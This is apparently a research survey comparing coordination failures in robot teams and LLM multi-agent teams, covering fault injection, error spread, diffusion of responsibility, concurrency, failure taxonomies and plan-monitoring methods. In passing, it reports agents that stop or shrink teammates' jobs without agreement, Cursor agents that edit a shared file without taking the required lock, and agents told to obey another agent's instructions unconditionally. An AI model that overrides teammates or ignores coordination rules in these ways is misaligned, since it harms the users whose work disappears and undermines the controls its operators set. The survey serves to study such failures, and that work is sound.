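The second route barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17% of runs with the flat team and 18% with the chain. Across all faults, changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, compared with 19% to 27% for switching to the flat structure.

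Different faults also needed different remedies. Zhou and colleagues found that resending messages and discarding duplicates fixed lost and repeated messages, while checking the evidence and fetching it again fixed incomplete or altered messages. Fetching it again did not work when the same fault affected every available route.

Because Zhou and colleagues inserted the faults themselves, their results show how teams cope with a damaged message but not how often one occurs.

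### How mistakes spread through a team

An agent can also start with a mistake that its teammates build on. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In "independent" teams, agents worked separately and software joined their answers without checking them. In "centralised" teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and reviewed it. In "decentralised" teams, agents debated as equals, and "hybrid" teams combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion. The nine models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each team could use about as much computation in total as the single agent.

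Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures are easy to misread. They estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused. To compare wrong results, Kim and colleagues divided the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

$$A = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}}$$

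By this measure, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. If a single agent failed 40% of its tasks, a team that failed 1.3 times as often would fail 52%.

That range doesn't show the large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, a single agent scored 35% and a centralised team 63%, a factor of about 0.57, so the team made far fewer errors. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time and an independent team only 17%, a factor of about 1.9.

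The financial work split into separate searches that agents could do at the same time. The planning task consisted of a few steps in a fixed order, and agents used up their budgets handing those steps to one another. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

The orchestrator's benefit depends on whether it catches mistakes or passes them on. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors as an infection and finds that they spread quickly in teams with a central hub or many connections, and more slowly in decentralised ones. In its simplest version, an error grows if

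$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which an error passes along a link, $\delta$ is the rate at which agents correct it, and $\rho(A)$ measures how well connected the team is. (Here $A$ is the table of links between agents.) For one orchestrator exchanging messages with nine workers, $\rho(A)$ is 3, so an error spreads if it passes along each link at more than a third of the rate at which agents correct it.

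This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result. An orchestrator that reviews its workers' answers raises the correction rate, but one that only forwards them can pass every error to the whole team in a few steps.

A more capable model can make the spread worse if it follows instructions too faithfully. Meiklejohn describes MAS-FIRE, a set of tests in which researchers told one agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally. GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness, compared with 70.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a generally weaker model.

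### Problems that nobody takes on

In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, 4 to 16 agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their users' jobs. The agents could message one another and stop one another's jobs, but none was assigned to decide which jobs mattered most. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent serving every user. Teams of Sonnet 5 agents achieved 12%, compared with 32% for a single agent.

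Many of the agents did nothing. In Sonnet 5 teams, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or from an average of about 2.6 active agents per team to about 1.6.

GPT-5.6 and Qwen agents stopped or shrank, on average, between four and seven of their teammates' jobs per run without agreement, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so it is hard to call it simply a failure, although the users whose jobs disappeared might consider it one.

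Adding an extra agent to lead the team improved results at every size. When Paliskara and colleagues also told the lead to rank jobs by value, the Claude teams with four or eight users did better than the single agent.

The single agent received every user's request directly, an advantage that has little to do with teamwork. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that most comparisons of this kind change the team's structure and its access to information at the same time. But the team did better with a lead, which suggests that the lack of a clear decision-maker accounted for part of the gap.

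Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for a similar effect in teams with a shared goal. A manager and eight coders built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. These goals were incompatible in the test data, where 28 of 100 patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each, so even if everyone else was discharged at $500, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient.

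The team's program caught fewer cases than one written by a single agent using the same model. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents do less about a problem because others could also deal with it. The coders in the team tended to stay within their own parts of the program. They were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Controlling for those three behaviours in a statistical model reduced the average gap from 24 points to four.

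This is good evidence, but it has limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the behaviours from the agents' records, knowing how each run had turned out. The same explanation worked less well in a second task, where teams built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The single agent is also a debatable standard, because a program that misses more patients spends less and so comes closer to the other goal.

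The most effective remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did a group chat or having agents review each other's work.

Stronger models did not consistently do better. Mythos Preview had the largest gap in the sepsis task but the smallest in the news task (three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others). Teams of 11 or 12 agents writing consulting proposals showed a clear gap with Opus 4.1, some gaps with Opus 4.7, and smaller ones with the other models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so the pattern may differ for other models.

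### How common each type of failure is

Controlled tests cannot show which failures are most common in practice. MAST, a classification of failures that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025, gives a better indication. They examined about 1,600 records of work by seven multi-agent systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 87%, and sorted the failures into 14 types. The table adds up the figures Meiklejohn gives for each type.

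| Group | Share of failures | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%) |
| Between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) |
| Checking the work | 24% | Checking it incorrectly (9.1%) |

These groups make coordination look more important than the individual types do. One type counted as a failure between agents, acting against one's own reasoning, can occur in an agent with no teammates. Without that type, the share of failures between agents falls to about 19%. Withholding information and ignoring a teammate's input, which clearly involve two agents, together account for less than 3%. MAST has no type for deadlock or for a task that is lost when the agent holding it disappears, so it cannot show how often those occur.

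A label such as "repeating steps" also describes what an observer saw and may reveal little about the cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest error, using Claude to read each record in full. Half of the errors began in the first 18% of the run, usually long before the visible failure. Only 11 of the 95 began in the agents' shared messages, task ownership or handovers.

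In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Agents in Silo-Bench and the clinic also often had the information they needed.

Some failures were not caused by the agents' decisions. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of the Magentic-One system. In 26 of those runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

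## Which robot-team failures recur in LLM teams

Four of the five main failures in robot teams have also occurred in teams of LLM agents. The exception is cascading reallocation, which nobody has yet clearly documented in LLM teams. A failure counts as recurring if an LLM team had the conditions that produce it in robot teams and someone observed the same outcome.

| Failure | Condition that produces it | Robot evidence | LLM evidence | Verdict |
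|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting commitments | Members commit to work without knowing about commitments that clash with theirs | Up to 85% of the plans that drone teams started were duplicates (simulation) | Cursor's planners created three packages for the same job (developer's report) | Recurs |
| Lost tokens | Only one member may act, it can stop without giving up that right, and the right has no time limit | A helicopter company waited indefinitely for a crashed scout (simulation) | Cursor's agents failed while holding a lock or never released it (developer's report) | Recurs in changed form |
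| Cascading reallocation | Gaining or losing one task changes which other tasks a member keeps | The release rule in drone auctions produces chains (worked examples, with indirect support from simulation) | Agents keep answering one another's updates, but tasks do not change hands (developer's guide) | Not yet shown |
| Deadlock | Each member of a circle waits for something the next one holds | Puck-collecting robots got stuck when others blocked the way (simulation) | Five agents sharing five forks deadlocked in up to 90% of runs (controlled test) | Recurs, in staged tests only |
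| Contention | Many members need the same limited resource at once | Waymo's cars waited for remote operators (real fleet) | Twenty Cursor agents did the work of two or three (developer's report) | Recurs |

The evidence is strongest for contention, partly because it has happened in a real fleet. Contention also depends least on how team members make decisions, because a queue grows whenever cars or programs send requests faster than a resource can serve them.

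Among conflicting commitments, duplicated plans are the closest match between robot and LLM teams. Xu's drones and Cursor's planners both started work without knowing that a teammate had already started the same work. Other LLM conflicts had different causes. Carlini's 16 agents collided because they all made the same choice, and the three agents that fought over a programming language had incompatible instructions from the start.

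Cursor's lock met all three conditions for a lost token, but one unreleased lock blocked the whole task list instead of a single task. Unlike a crashed scout, some agents were still running while they kept the lock. The LLM evidence is more direct than the evidence from token-passing drones, because Xu's published comparisons did not vary message loss.

The evidence on deadlock is less direct for both robots and LLM agents. Some of the blocked robots may not have been deadlocked, because a robot can be stuck behind one that is not waiting for it. The fork test's strict definition also counted deadlocks that the agents might have escaped. The closest report from a working team is that some of Cursor's agents tried to acquire a lock they already held, which would have caused a deadlock if they then waited for it.

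### Cascading reallocation

The closest direct report is in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers. It describes "reactive loops" in teams that share a store of findings. Agent A adds a finding, agent B reads it and adds a follow-up, A responds, and the exchange continues without converging.

Anthropic considers these loops harder to deal with than duplicate work or simultaneous edits, which developers can handle with locks, version numbers or separate areas of work. A loop needs a stopping condition, such as a time limit, a set number of cycles without a new finding, or a designated agent's decision that the answer is good enough.

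These agents react to each other without settling, so a reactive loop is a form of churn, even though A and B keep their original roles. The guide describes no particular incident and gives no count, so it cannot show how often such loops occur.

Other reports of loops are even less like a cascade. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in working deployments, including runaway loops and unlimited retries, both of which can occur in an agent with no teammates.

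Cursor's broken builds come closer in one respect, because a single typing mistake drew many workers away from their tasks. However, each worker left its task because of the mistake itself, not because another worker had moved.

Most LLM teams lack the conditions for such a cascade. A drone in an auction plans several tasks ahead and can lose any of them to a higher bid. Cursor's workers and Carlini's agents had one task at a time and normally kept it until they finished. The lack of reported cascades is therefore weak evidence about what LLM agents would do if developers let them bid for long lists of tasks.

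### The argument for a common cause

Yang and colleagues argue in their position paper that many apparent failures of teamwork are really problems of concurrency, which arise when several programs read and change the same data at the same time. They write only about LLM teams, but their argument could also explain some of the robot failures. Their main example involves two coding agents:

1. Agent A reads a file, utils.py, that contains a function called f_A.
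2. A starts to write a second file, main.py, which will use that function.
3. While A is still working, agent B reorganises utils.py and renames the function func_A.
4. A saves main.py, which now calls a function that does not exist.

Each agent did its task correctly, given what it had read, and the program broke only because their work overlapped. If A had finished before B started, B could have found the call in main.py and updated it. If B had finished before A started, A would have read the new name.

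In the formal version of the argument, the team is *n* agents, each with its own internal state, in a shared environment $\mathcal{E}$. An action is a read if it leaves $\mathcal{E}$ unchanged and a write if it changes $\mathcal{E}$. Anything another agent can change belongs to the environment, so sending a message is a write because it changes the recipient's mailbox. An agent's context window is part of its internal state.

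Let $r_A(x)$ mean that A reads $x$, and $w_B(x)$ that B writes to it. The example is a stale read, with utils.py as $x$ and main.py as $y$:

$$r_A(x) \rightarrow w_B(x) \rightarrow w_A(y)$$

In a lost update, both agents read the same version of a file and then save their own changes to it:

$$r_A(x) \rightarrow r_B(x) \rightarrow w_A(x) \rightarrow w_B(x)$$

B's version replaces A's, so A's change is lost without either agent noticing. Both sequences violate isolation, the requirement that the result match what the agents could have produced by working one at a time in some order.

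Reasoning changes nothing in the environment, but it takes time. Yang and colleagues point out that a model may think for seconds or minutes, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. Suppose an agent relies on a file that its teammates change at random times, on average once every ten minutes. If the agent acts five seconds after reading the file, the chance that its information is out of date is less than 1%. If it thinks for five minutes first, the chance is 39%.

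The flood drones had a similar problem when C missed A's claim to area 2. Yang and colleagues describe a close LLM equivalent, in which one agent announces a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before receiving the correction.

The delay has a different cause in LLM teams, however. C never received the message, so repeating it would have helped. An LLM agent may still be reasoning from the old plan while the correction sits unread in its mailbox, and a second copy would also sit unread.

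Stale reads and lost updates also don't explain several of the failures. When an agent forgets to release a lock, its teammates are correct that the lock is still there. Waymo's operators would have had too many requests even if every car had known about all the others. Using locks to prevent stale reads can also cause deadlock, because agents can end up waiting for one another.

### How strong the evidence is

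The best evidence comes from Geng and Neubig's *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026). They built CAID, a system in which a manager divides a programming project and gives each "engineer" agent its own copy of the code. Engineers test their work before the manager merges it, and engineers must resolve any conflicts their changes cause.

Geng and Neubig compared CAID with a single agent and with a team that shared one workspace. In that team, the manager assigned the engineers separate files and warned them not to interfere with one another. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores are percentages.

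| Task | One agent | Team, shared workspace | Team, separate workspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing research papers (two engineers) | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Writing Python libraries (four engineers) | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

Yang and colleagues cite only the first row. Separate workspaces did better on both tasks, which supports their argument that preventing interference matters. But the second row shows that a team can share a workspace and still do better than one agent.

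Geng and Neubig attribute the difference to how easily the manager could divide the work. The libraries came with a file structure and tests that showed which parts depended on which. For the papers, the manager had to infer a plan before dividing the work. Poor planning may therefore account for some of the shared-workspace team's trouble with the papers.

A planning failure is clearer in two CAID runs on one of the libraries, which passed 34.3% and 8.7% of its tests. The engineers had separate workspaces both times, but in the worse run the manager never assigned anyone to a file that much of the library depended on. Tambe's helicopter company likewise stopped because its orders left out the scouting role.

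Even with separate workspaces, CAID took longer than a single agent on both the papers and the libraries. It cost about twice as much on the papers and more than four times as much on the libraries.

The position paper's other figures are harder to accept. It says concurrency caused 67.1% of failures in Silo-Bench, the test that spreads information across several agents. It gets that figure by adding two types of failure reported in *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026): submitting an answer too early (37.2%) and failing to agree on one (29.9%).

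These percentages are out of about 300 runs, including successful ones. At least one of the two problems occurred in 135 runs (about 45%), and both occurred in 67.

Stale reads probably did not cause these failures either, because the agents worked in synchronised rounds and nobody changed the original data during a run. In one case, an agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents were bad at judging whether they had enough information and at combining it.

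Three researchers worked on both papers, and the two explanations are partly compatible. Software that blocked any answer until every agent had reported would have prevented many early submissions, even though the agents' poor judgement caused them.

Yang and colleagues also cite the "inter-agent misalignment" category from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which they put at 36.9% of failures and attribute to stale reads and inconsistent data. That explanation does not fit the category's three most common types well, because none of them requires a teammate to have changed anything. The most common is agents acting against their own reasoning. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists the next two as drifting from the task (7.4% of failures) and failing to ask for clarification (6.8%).

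A failed run may have more than one cause, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure. The failures included in the percentage for one cause may therefore have other causes too.

The position paper also reports two comparisons about scheduling. A system called CodeR solved 22% of its programming problems with a graph that put dependent tasks in order and 10% without it, which suggests that order matters. Another system, MegaAgent, took 800 seconds when groups of agents worked in parallel and 4,505 seconds when they did not, but this shows only that parallel work can save time.

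The evidence shows that concurrency causes some failures and that separate workspaces can help, but it does not show that concurrency causes most failures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks cannot distinguish failures caused by concurrency from those caused by agents' limited ability, and they call for tests that vary how much agents compete for the same data.

### Why robot results may not transfer

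A robot running CBBA, the auction method, cannot keep a task after its software releases it. Choi and colleagues' proof that the bidding will settle relies on every robot following the rules. An LLM agent instructed to follow the same rules might keep the task anyway, just as some of Cursor's agents edited the shared file without acquiring the lock. Yang and colleagues expect prompts about shared resources to give only limited and brittle guarantees.

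Robot results should therefore transfer better when software enforces the rules. If a program rejects every out-of-date edit, it doesn't matter whether the agent understands why. But software can enforce only rules that it can check. It can refuse a second claim to a task, but it cannot easily tell whether a function behaves the way an agent promised it would.

Another difference is how often team members make the same mistake. Bjerknes and Winfield's model of swarm reliability assumes that robots fail independently, so spare robots can replace broken ones up to a point. Copies of one LLM, however, may all misread the same instruction. Reid and colleagues call this "monoculture collapse" and warn that agents can also reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently.

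Robots with identical software can fail together too, as Waymo's cars did in the power cut, so the difference is one of degree.

Mistakes are often easier to correct in software. A munition used in a duplicate attack is gone, but if two agents write the same function, one can delete its version. The duplicate still uses computing time, but because it can be deleted, a short lease makes more sense for a coding task than for a munition. This advantage disappears when an agent does something irreversible, such as sending an email or, in many cases, using an outside service.

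LLM agents can also negotiate about situations their designers did not foresee. Tambe's pilots had a fixed set of messages, so a new kind of problem often required a new rule. Anthropic's agents with conflicting instructions could explain the conflict to one another and ask a human to resolve it. But messages did not improve the success rate of Khatua and colleagues' pairs of GPT-5 agents, and reactive loops are themselves made up of agents responding to one another.

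In all these cases, agents fail to coordinate, getting in one another's way or leaving work undone. None of the cases involves unwanted coordination, in which agents successfully work together when the people responsible for them did not want them to.

Evidence about LLM teams also goes out of date faster. CBBA's rules haven't changed since 2009, so the original proof still applies to any team that uses them. By contrast, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 agents settled almost all their conflicts over the programming language, while older models often ended them by force or left them unresolved. The fork test and Silo-Bench used models from 2025, so their failure rates may be too high for current models.

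However, Srinivasan and colleagues found mixed results for stronger models, which shows that progress is uneven. A failure rate measured on an older model may not apply to a newer one, even if the newer model still fails in the same way.

### Very large teams

Yang and colleagues argue that better models will not be enough, because some conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows. Their argument holds if the agents keep changing the same data, but conflict is less of a problem if they can work separately and combine their results later.

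Silo-Bench shows that the effect of team size depends on the type of task. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a single result from each of the others. Teams using the model DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 85% of these tasks with two agents and 41% with 100. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting, any agent may need information from any other. Success on these fell from 36% with two agents to zero with 50.

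Larger teams received larger problems, which explains part of this decline but not all of it. When Liu and colleagues gave all the data to a single agent running on another model, GPT-OSS-120B, it solved 27% of the hardest tasks at the size used for teams of 50, while the teams solved none.

Adding agents can help up to a point even when the parts of a project depend on one another. In Geng and Neubig's library task, four engineer agents did better than two, but eight did worse than four. With eight, the smaller assignments produced more conflicts to resolve, and the manager had more work to track.

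OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, a far larger team of AI agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. They proved that under these equations, a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

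OpenAI divided the work before the agents began. It asked some groups to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. Agents could communicate within their own group, and OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Its researchers later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and include them in new prompts. They also moved agents from other problems to this one once it looked promising.

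Another AI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A search for a proof can succeed despite poor coordination because the team needs only one correct proof. A group that duplicates another's work or reaches a dead end wastes computing time but doesn't damage the result. Building a browser requires better coordination because its parts have to work together.

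The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. If 10,000 agents sent them all, each sent about 270 on average, or roughly three an hour. OpenAI does not report how many agents duplicated work, waited for others or pursued abandoned approaches.

The run shows that a team of 10,000 agents can succeed, but it provides little evidence about efficiency. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI did not report trying a smaller team on the main problem under the same conditions, so it is unclear how many agents the proof required.

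## Detecting disagreement in robot teams

Some of the failures in Tambe's helicopter teams lasted indefinitely because no pilot noticed anything wrong. From the late 1990s, Kaminka, Tambe and colleagues developed ways for team members to detect such failures by watching one another. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes a typical case. A scout and two attackers reached a waypoint, where the attackers landed while the scout flew ahead to look for the enemy. The scout found the enemy and radioed the attackers to come forward. One attacker didn't receive the message, so it kept waiting while the scout and the other attacker continued the mission.

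Each pilot assumed that its teammates were still following the same plan, because it had received no message to the contrary. People watching the simulation usually spotted such failures quickly, even when they didn't know the cause. Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of similar reports from the helicopter simulation and from simulated robot soccer. In a preliminary count, at least 30% of the reported failures involved a breakdown between teammates.

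Kaminka and Tambe had pilots infer their teammates' plans from what they could see, because constant status reports would have required too much radio traffic and in some cases the radio had failed.

### Inferring and comparing plans

The method has three steps:

1. The monitoring pilot starts with a library of plans, arranged from general to specific, that lists the actions each plan involves.
2. It watches each teammate and keeps every plan that fits the teammate's actions.
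3. It compares the plans that the whole team should share, starting with the most general. If two members have different plans at the same level, the team disagrees. Plans that each pilot chooses for itself don't count.

Kaminka and Bowling (2001), in *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents*, apply this to the attacker that missed the message. It knows its own plan is to wait for the scout. The scout has landed, which fits either the plan to join up, in which the attackers fly to the scout, or an order to halt. The other attacker is flying forward, which fits either joining up or an ordinary flight. This gives four possible combinations of plans.

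To rank them, Kaminka and Tambe use a measure called coherence:

$$\text{coherence} = \frac{\text{number of agents}}{\text{number of different team plans}}$$

| Monitoring attacker | Other attacker | Scout | Different plans | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Fly | Join up | 3 | 1 |
| Wait | Fly | Halt | 3 | 1 |
| Wait | Join up | Join up | 2 | 1.5 |
| Wait | Join up | Halt | 3 | 1 |

The attacker assumes that its teammates are trying to agree and will usually succeed, so it chooses the most coherent combination. In this case, that combination is the true one. If all three pilots had shared a plan, the coherence would have been 3. None of the four combinations reaches 3, so the attacker can be sure there is a disagreement, even if it is wrong about its teammates' plans.

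### False alarms and missed failures

Choosing the most coherent combination never causes a false alarm, as long as each teammate's true plan is among the candidates. If the whole team shares a plan, the combination that assigns that plan to everyone has the highest possible coherence. Any combination that ties with it also assigns the same plan to everyone, so the monitor raises no alarm.

The rule can miss a failure when a teammate's actions fit more than one plan. Suppose both attackers fail to detect the waypoint and keep flying, while the scout detects it and goes ahead to look for the enemy. The scout would be flying in either case, so the attackers assume it is still following the route with them.

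Choosing the least coherent combination instead catches every disagreement but can cause false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe prove that no fixed rule based only on coherence can avoid both missed disagreements and false alarms. For example, an attacker sees the same thing whether or not the flying scout has detected the waypoint, so a fixed rule gives the same answer in both situations and is wrong in one of them.

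Kaminka and Tambe tested the rules on all eight combinations of pilots detecting or missing the waypoint. The pilots disagreed in six of them.

| Monitor | Rule | Disagreements detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | Most coherent | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| One attacker | Least coherent | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Scout | Most coherent | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 |

A single attacker can also apply both rules. If the rules agree, their answer is correct. If they differ, the attacker has to check, for example by radio. With both rules, it would need to check four of the eight cases, compared with all eight if it used only the least coherent combination and checked every alarm.

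When all three pilots monitored one another using the most coherent combination, at least one of them caught each disagreement. The scout alone would have caught them all in this test, but only because the attackers fly along the route and land at the waypoint, so the scout could always tell which plan they were following.

### Who has to watch whom

An agent is a key agent for two plans if an observer can always tell from its actions which of the two it is *not* following. Formally, let $M(A,B/P)$ be the set of plans that agent $A$ considers possible when agent $B$ is following plan $P$. Then $B$ is a key agent for plans $P_1$ and $P_2$ if, for every observer $A$,

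$$M(A,B/P_1) \cap M(A,B/P_2) = \emptyset$$

The helicopters had four main team plans:

| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the route | Fly | Fly |
| Wait at the waypoint | Land | Fly |
| Halt as ordered | Land | Land |
| Join up with the scout | Fly | Land |

Every row is different, so any two plans have at least one key agent, but that agent is sometimes the scout. If the scout lands to join up while both attackers are still flying the route, the attackers can detect the disagreement from the scout's landing, but the scout can't detect it because attackers fly in both plans.

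Kaminka and Tambe prove that if every pair of plans has a key agent and every member watches all the key agents, at least one member will notice each disagreement, with no false alarms. That member can then warn the others.

Kaminka and Bowling later proved that the key agents for a pair of plans still have to watch one another, but every other member needs to watch only one of them. Suppose a team has only two plans, and ordinary members A and B are following different ones. A watches key agent K, and B watches key agent L. If either key agent's plan differs from its watcher's, the watcher notices. Otherwise K and L are following different plans, and they notice the difference themselves.

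In a team of 200 with ten key agents for a pair of plans, for example, this reduces the number of watching links from 1,990 to 280.

Even the reduced requirement was hard to meet in robot soccer. A player could typically see only two or three key teammates, and the players met the requirement by sight alone in only about 5% of thousands of recorded game situations. Kaminka and Bowling conjectured that having each key agent watch, or be watched by, one other key agent would be enough. The players would have met that condition in more than 70% of the situations.

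The conjecture can't be right as stated, because four players could split into two pairs in which each player watches only their partner. If one pair played while the other stood still, nobody would notice the disagreement. The links would at least have to connect the whole team. Kaminka's 2009 paper keeps the stricter requirement that all the key agents watch one another. It also notes that any agent can become a key agent by broadcasting its current plan, so a few well-chosen messages can help where team members can't see enough.

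A central monitor needs to watch only the key agents, because it can't detect a disagreement by watching anyone else. But it has to watch all of them, since any key agent it skips may be the only one following a different plan. In the worst case, every team member is a key agent. For example, every soccer player stands still when the referee stops the game and moves freely during play, so all 11 players on a team are key agents for those two plans. Even a monitor that watches everyone can miss a disagreement if some members' actions are ambiguous.

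### Avoiding millions of combinations

The number of combinations grows quickly with team size. If each of 20 agents could be following either of two plans, there are $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. With 40 agents there are about a trillion.

Kaminka and Bowling's algorithm, YOYO, avoids this by representing only the states in which the team agrees. If no such state fits the observations, the team must disagree. In a team with no subteams, this means looking for a plan on every member's list. In the helicopter example, the lists are {wait}, {fly, join up} and {join up, halt}. No plan is on all three, so YOYO reports a disagreement without checking the four combinations.

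Larger teams often have subteams that should follow different plans. Soccer defenders and forwards have different jobs during play, but they should all agree on whether play has stopped. YOYO therefore also uses a chart of the subteams and the plans each may follow. Suppose a defender thinks the referee has stopped the game, but sees a forward running towards the opponents' goal. Attacking is part of the plan for playing, which the whole team should share, so YOYO reports a disagreement. If both were following the plan for playing, YOYO would not report their different jobs as a disagreement.

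YOYO can't identify which members disagree or how many do. It also misses the same ambiguous failures as a central monitor that chooses the most coherent combination.

Kaminka and Bowling compared the speed of YOYO and the earlier method, which keeps a separate copy of the plan library for each agent. They ran 30 trials for each team size, up to 3,000 agents, using randomly generated observations. At 3,000 agents, the earlier method took an average of 400 to 650 seconds of computing time in three of the four settings, while YOYO took less than half a second. In the fourth setting, the observations were unambiguous, so the number of combinations in the earlier method did not grow.

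YOYO was clearly much faster, but the test shows only how quickly it can process observations. No team of 3,000 carried out a mission, so the test doesn't show how many disagreements YOYO would catch in a real team, where members might be hidden from view.

### How long disagreements last

Kaminka and Tambe also used their comparison of plans to measure how quickly soccer players came to agree. They started timing when one player in a subteam chose a new shared plan and stopped when every player in the subteam was following the same one. For this test they used records of the players' plans, so they didn't have to infer them.

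They compared two of their own teams, from 1997 and 1998, by having each play the same opponent. The 1997 team played about 15 games with messages and 15 without, and the 1998 team played 30 of each. The table gives the average time to agreement in simulation steps (a game has 6,000).

| Three-player subteam | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Goalies, 1997 | 32.8 | 5.8 |
| Defenders, 1997 | 57.5 | 6.8 |
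| Goalies, 1998 | 13.3 | 3.7 |
| Defenders, 1998 | 13.0 | 4.0 |

Messages helped both teams, but the 1998 team depended on them less. Kaminka and Tambe attribute this to its players' better perception of the game, which let them choose the right plan without being told.

They conclude that the 1998 team could do without messages fairly safely, but the scores only weakly support this. Without messages, the 1997 team's average losing margin rose from 3.4 goals to 4.4, and the 1998 team's from 1.5 to 2.1. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the second was more than half as large, and 30 games of each kind may have been too few to confirm it.

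### Listening to a team's messages

A monitor may be unable to see the team. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, describe OVERSEER, a system that follows a team by listening to its routine messages. They tested it on teams of 11 to 20 agents that simulated evacuating civilians and ran on computers across the United States.

The agents coordinated using STEAM, which sends messages selectively, so a team of 11 exchanged only about 100 messages per run. Reporting every start and end of a plan would have taken about 2,000 messages, and regular status reports about 50,000. But the team was hard to follow from so few messages, because its members changed state about 20 times for every message.

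When OVERSEER modelled each agent separately, it identified the team's state correctly less than 4% of the time. Three additions made it much more accurate:

- It assumed that members who should share a plan did share it, so one agent's message also gave information about its teammates.
- It used the average length of each plan to estimate when agents would move on.
- It learned from an earlier run which changes of plan the team normally announced. If somebody always announced the end of a flight and nobody had done so yet, the team was probably still flying.

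With all three, average accuracy rose to 84%, ranging from 72% to 97% in individual runs. Five people new to the task, working from the same messages, averaged no more than 70% even on their best run. Kaminka himself, serving as the expert, did better than OVERSEER on one of three runs and worse on the other two, but this is only a rough comparison because he already knew the test runs.

In three of the runs, Kaminka and colleagues then kept OVERSEER from seeing a random 10% of the messages, which the team still received. Accuracy fell by less than eight percentage points in two runs and by slightly more than ten in the third.

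These results show that OVERSEER can follow a team that is coordinating well. They are weaker evidence that it can detect disagreement, because much of its accuracy comes from assuming that teammates agree. Its model can't represent a member that has left the team's shared plan, though additional checks can reveal many such cases. The learned predictions also worked less well in two runs where more agents crashed or stopped responding. In those runs, silence could mean that an agent had failed, not that it was still busy.

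### Finding the cause

A pilot that detects a disagreement must find the cause before it can fix the problem. Kaminka and Tambe's first method works backwards from the conditions that start and end each plan. If one pilot has just started waiting at the waypoint, it must believe it has reached the waypoint. If another is still flying the route, it must believe it hasn't, so these contradictory beliefs are the likely cause of the disagreement.

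Diagnosis requires more accurate information than detection. In one test, neither attacker received the scout's message. The scout detected a disagreement but misdiagnosed it, guessing that the attackers had landed because of an order to halt.

In *Diagnosing a Team of Agents*, Kalech and Kaminka adapted diagnosis to larger teams. Their diagnosing agent queries every member for its current plan, groups members that have the same role and plan, and then queries one representative of each group about its beliefs. They tested this on teams of 2 to 150 simulated helicopter pilots, with about 60 failures for each team size. The pilots had two roles and four possible plans, so even a team of 150 could have at most eight groups.

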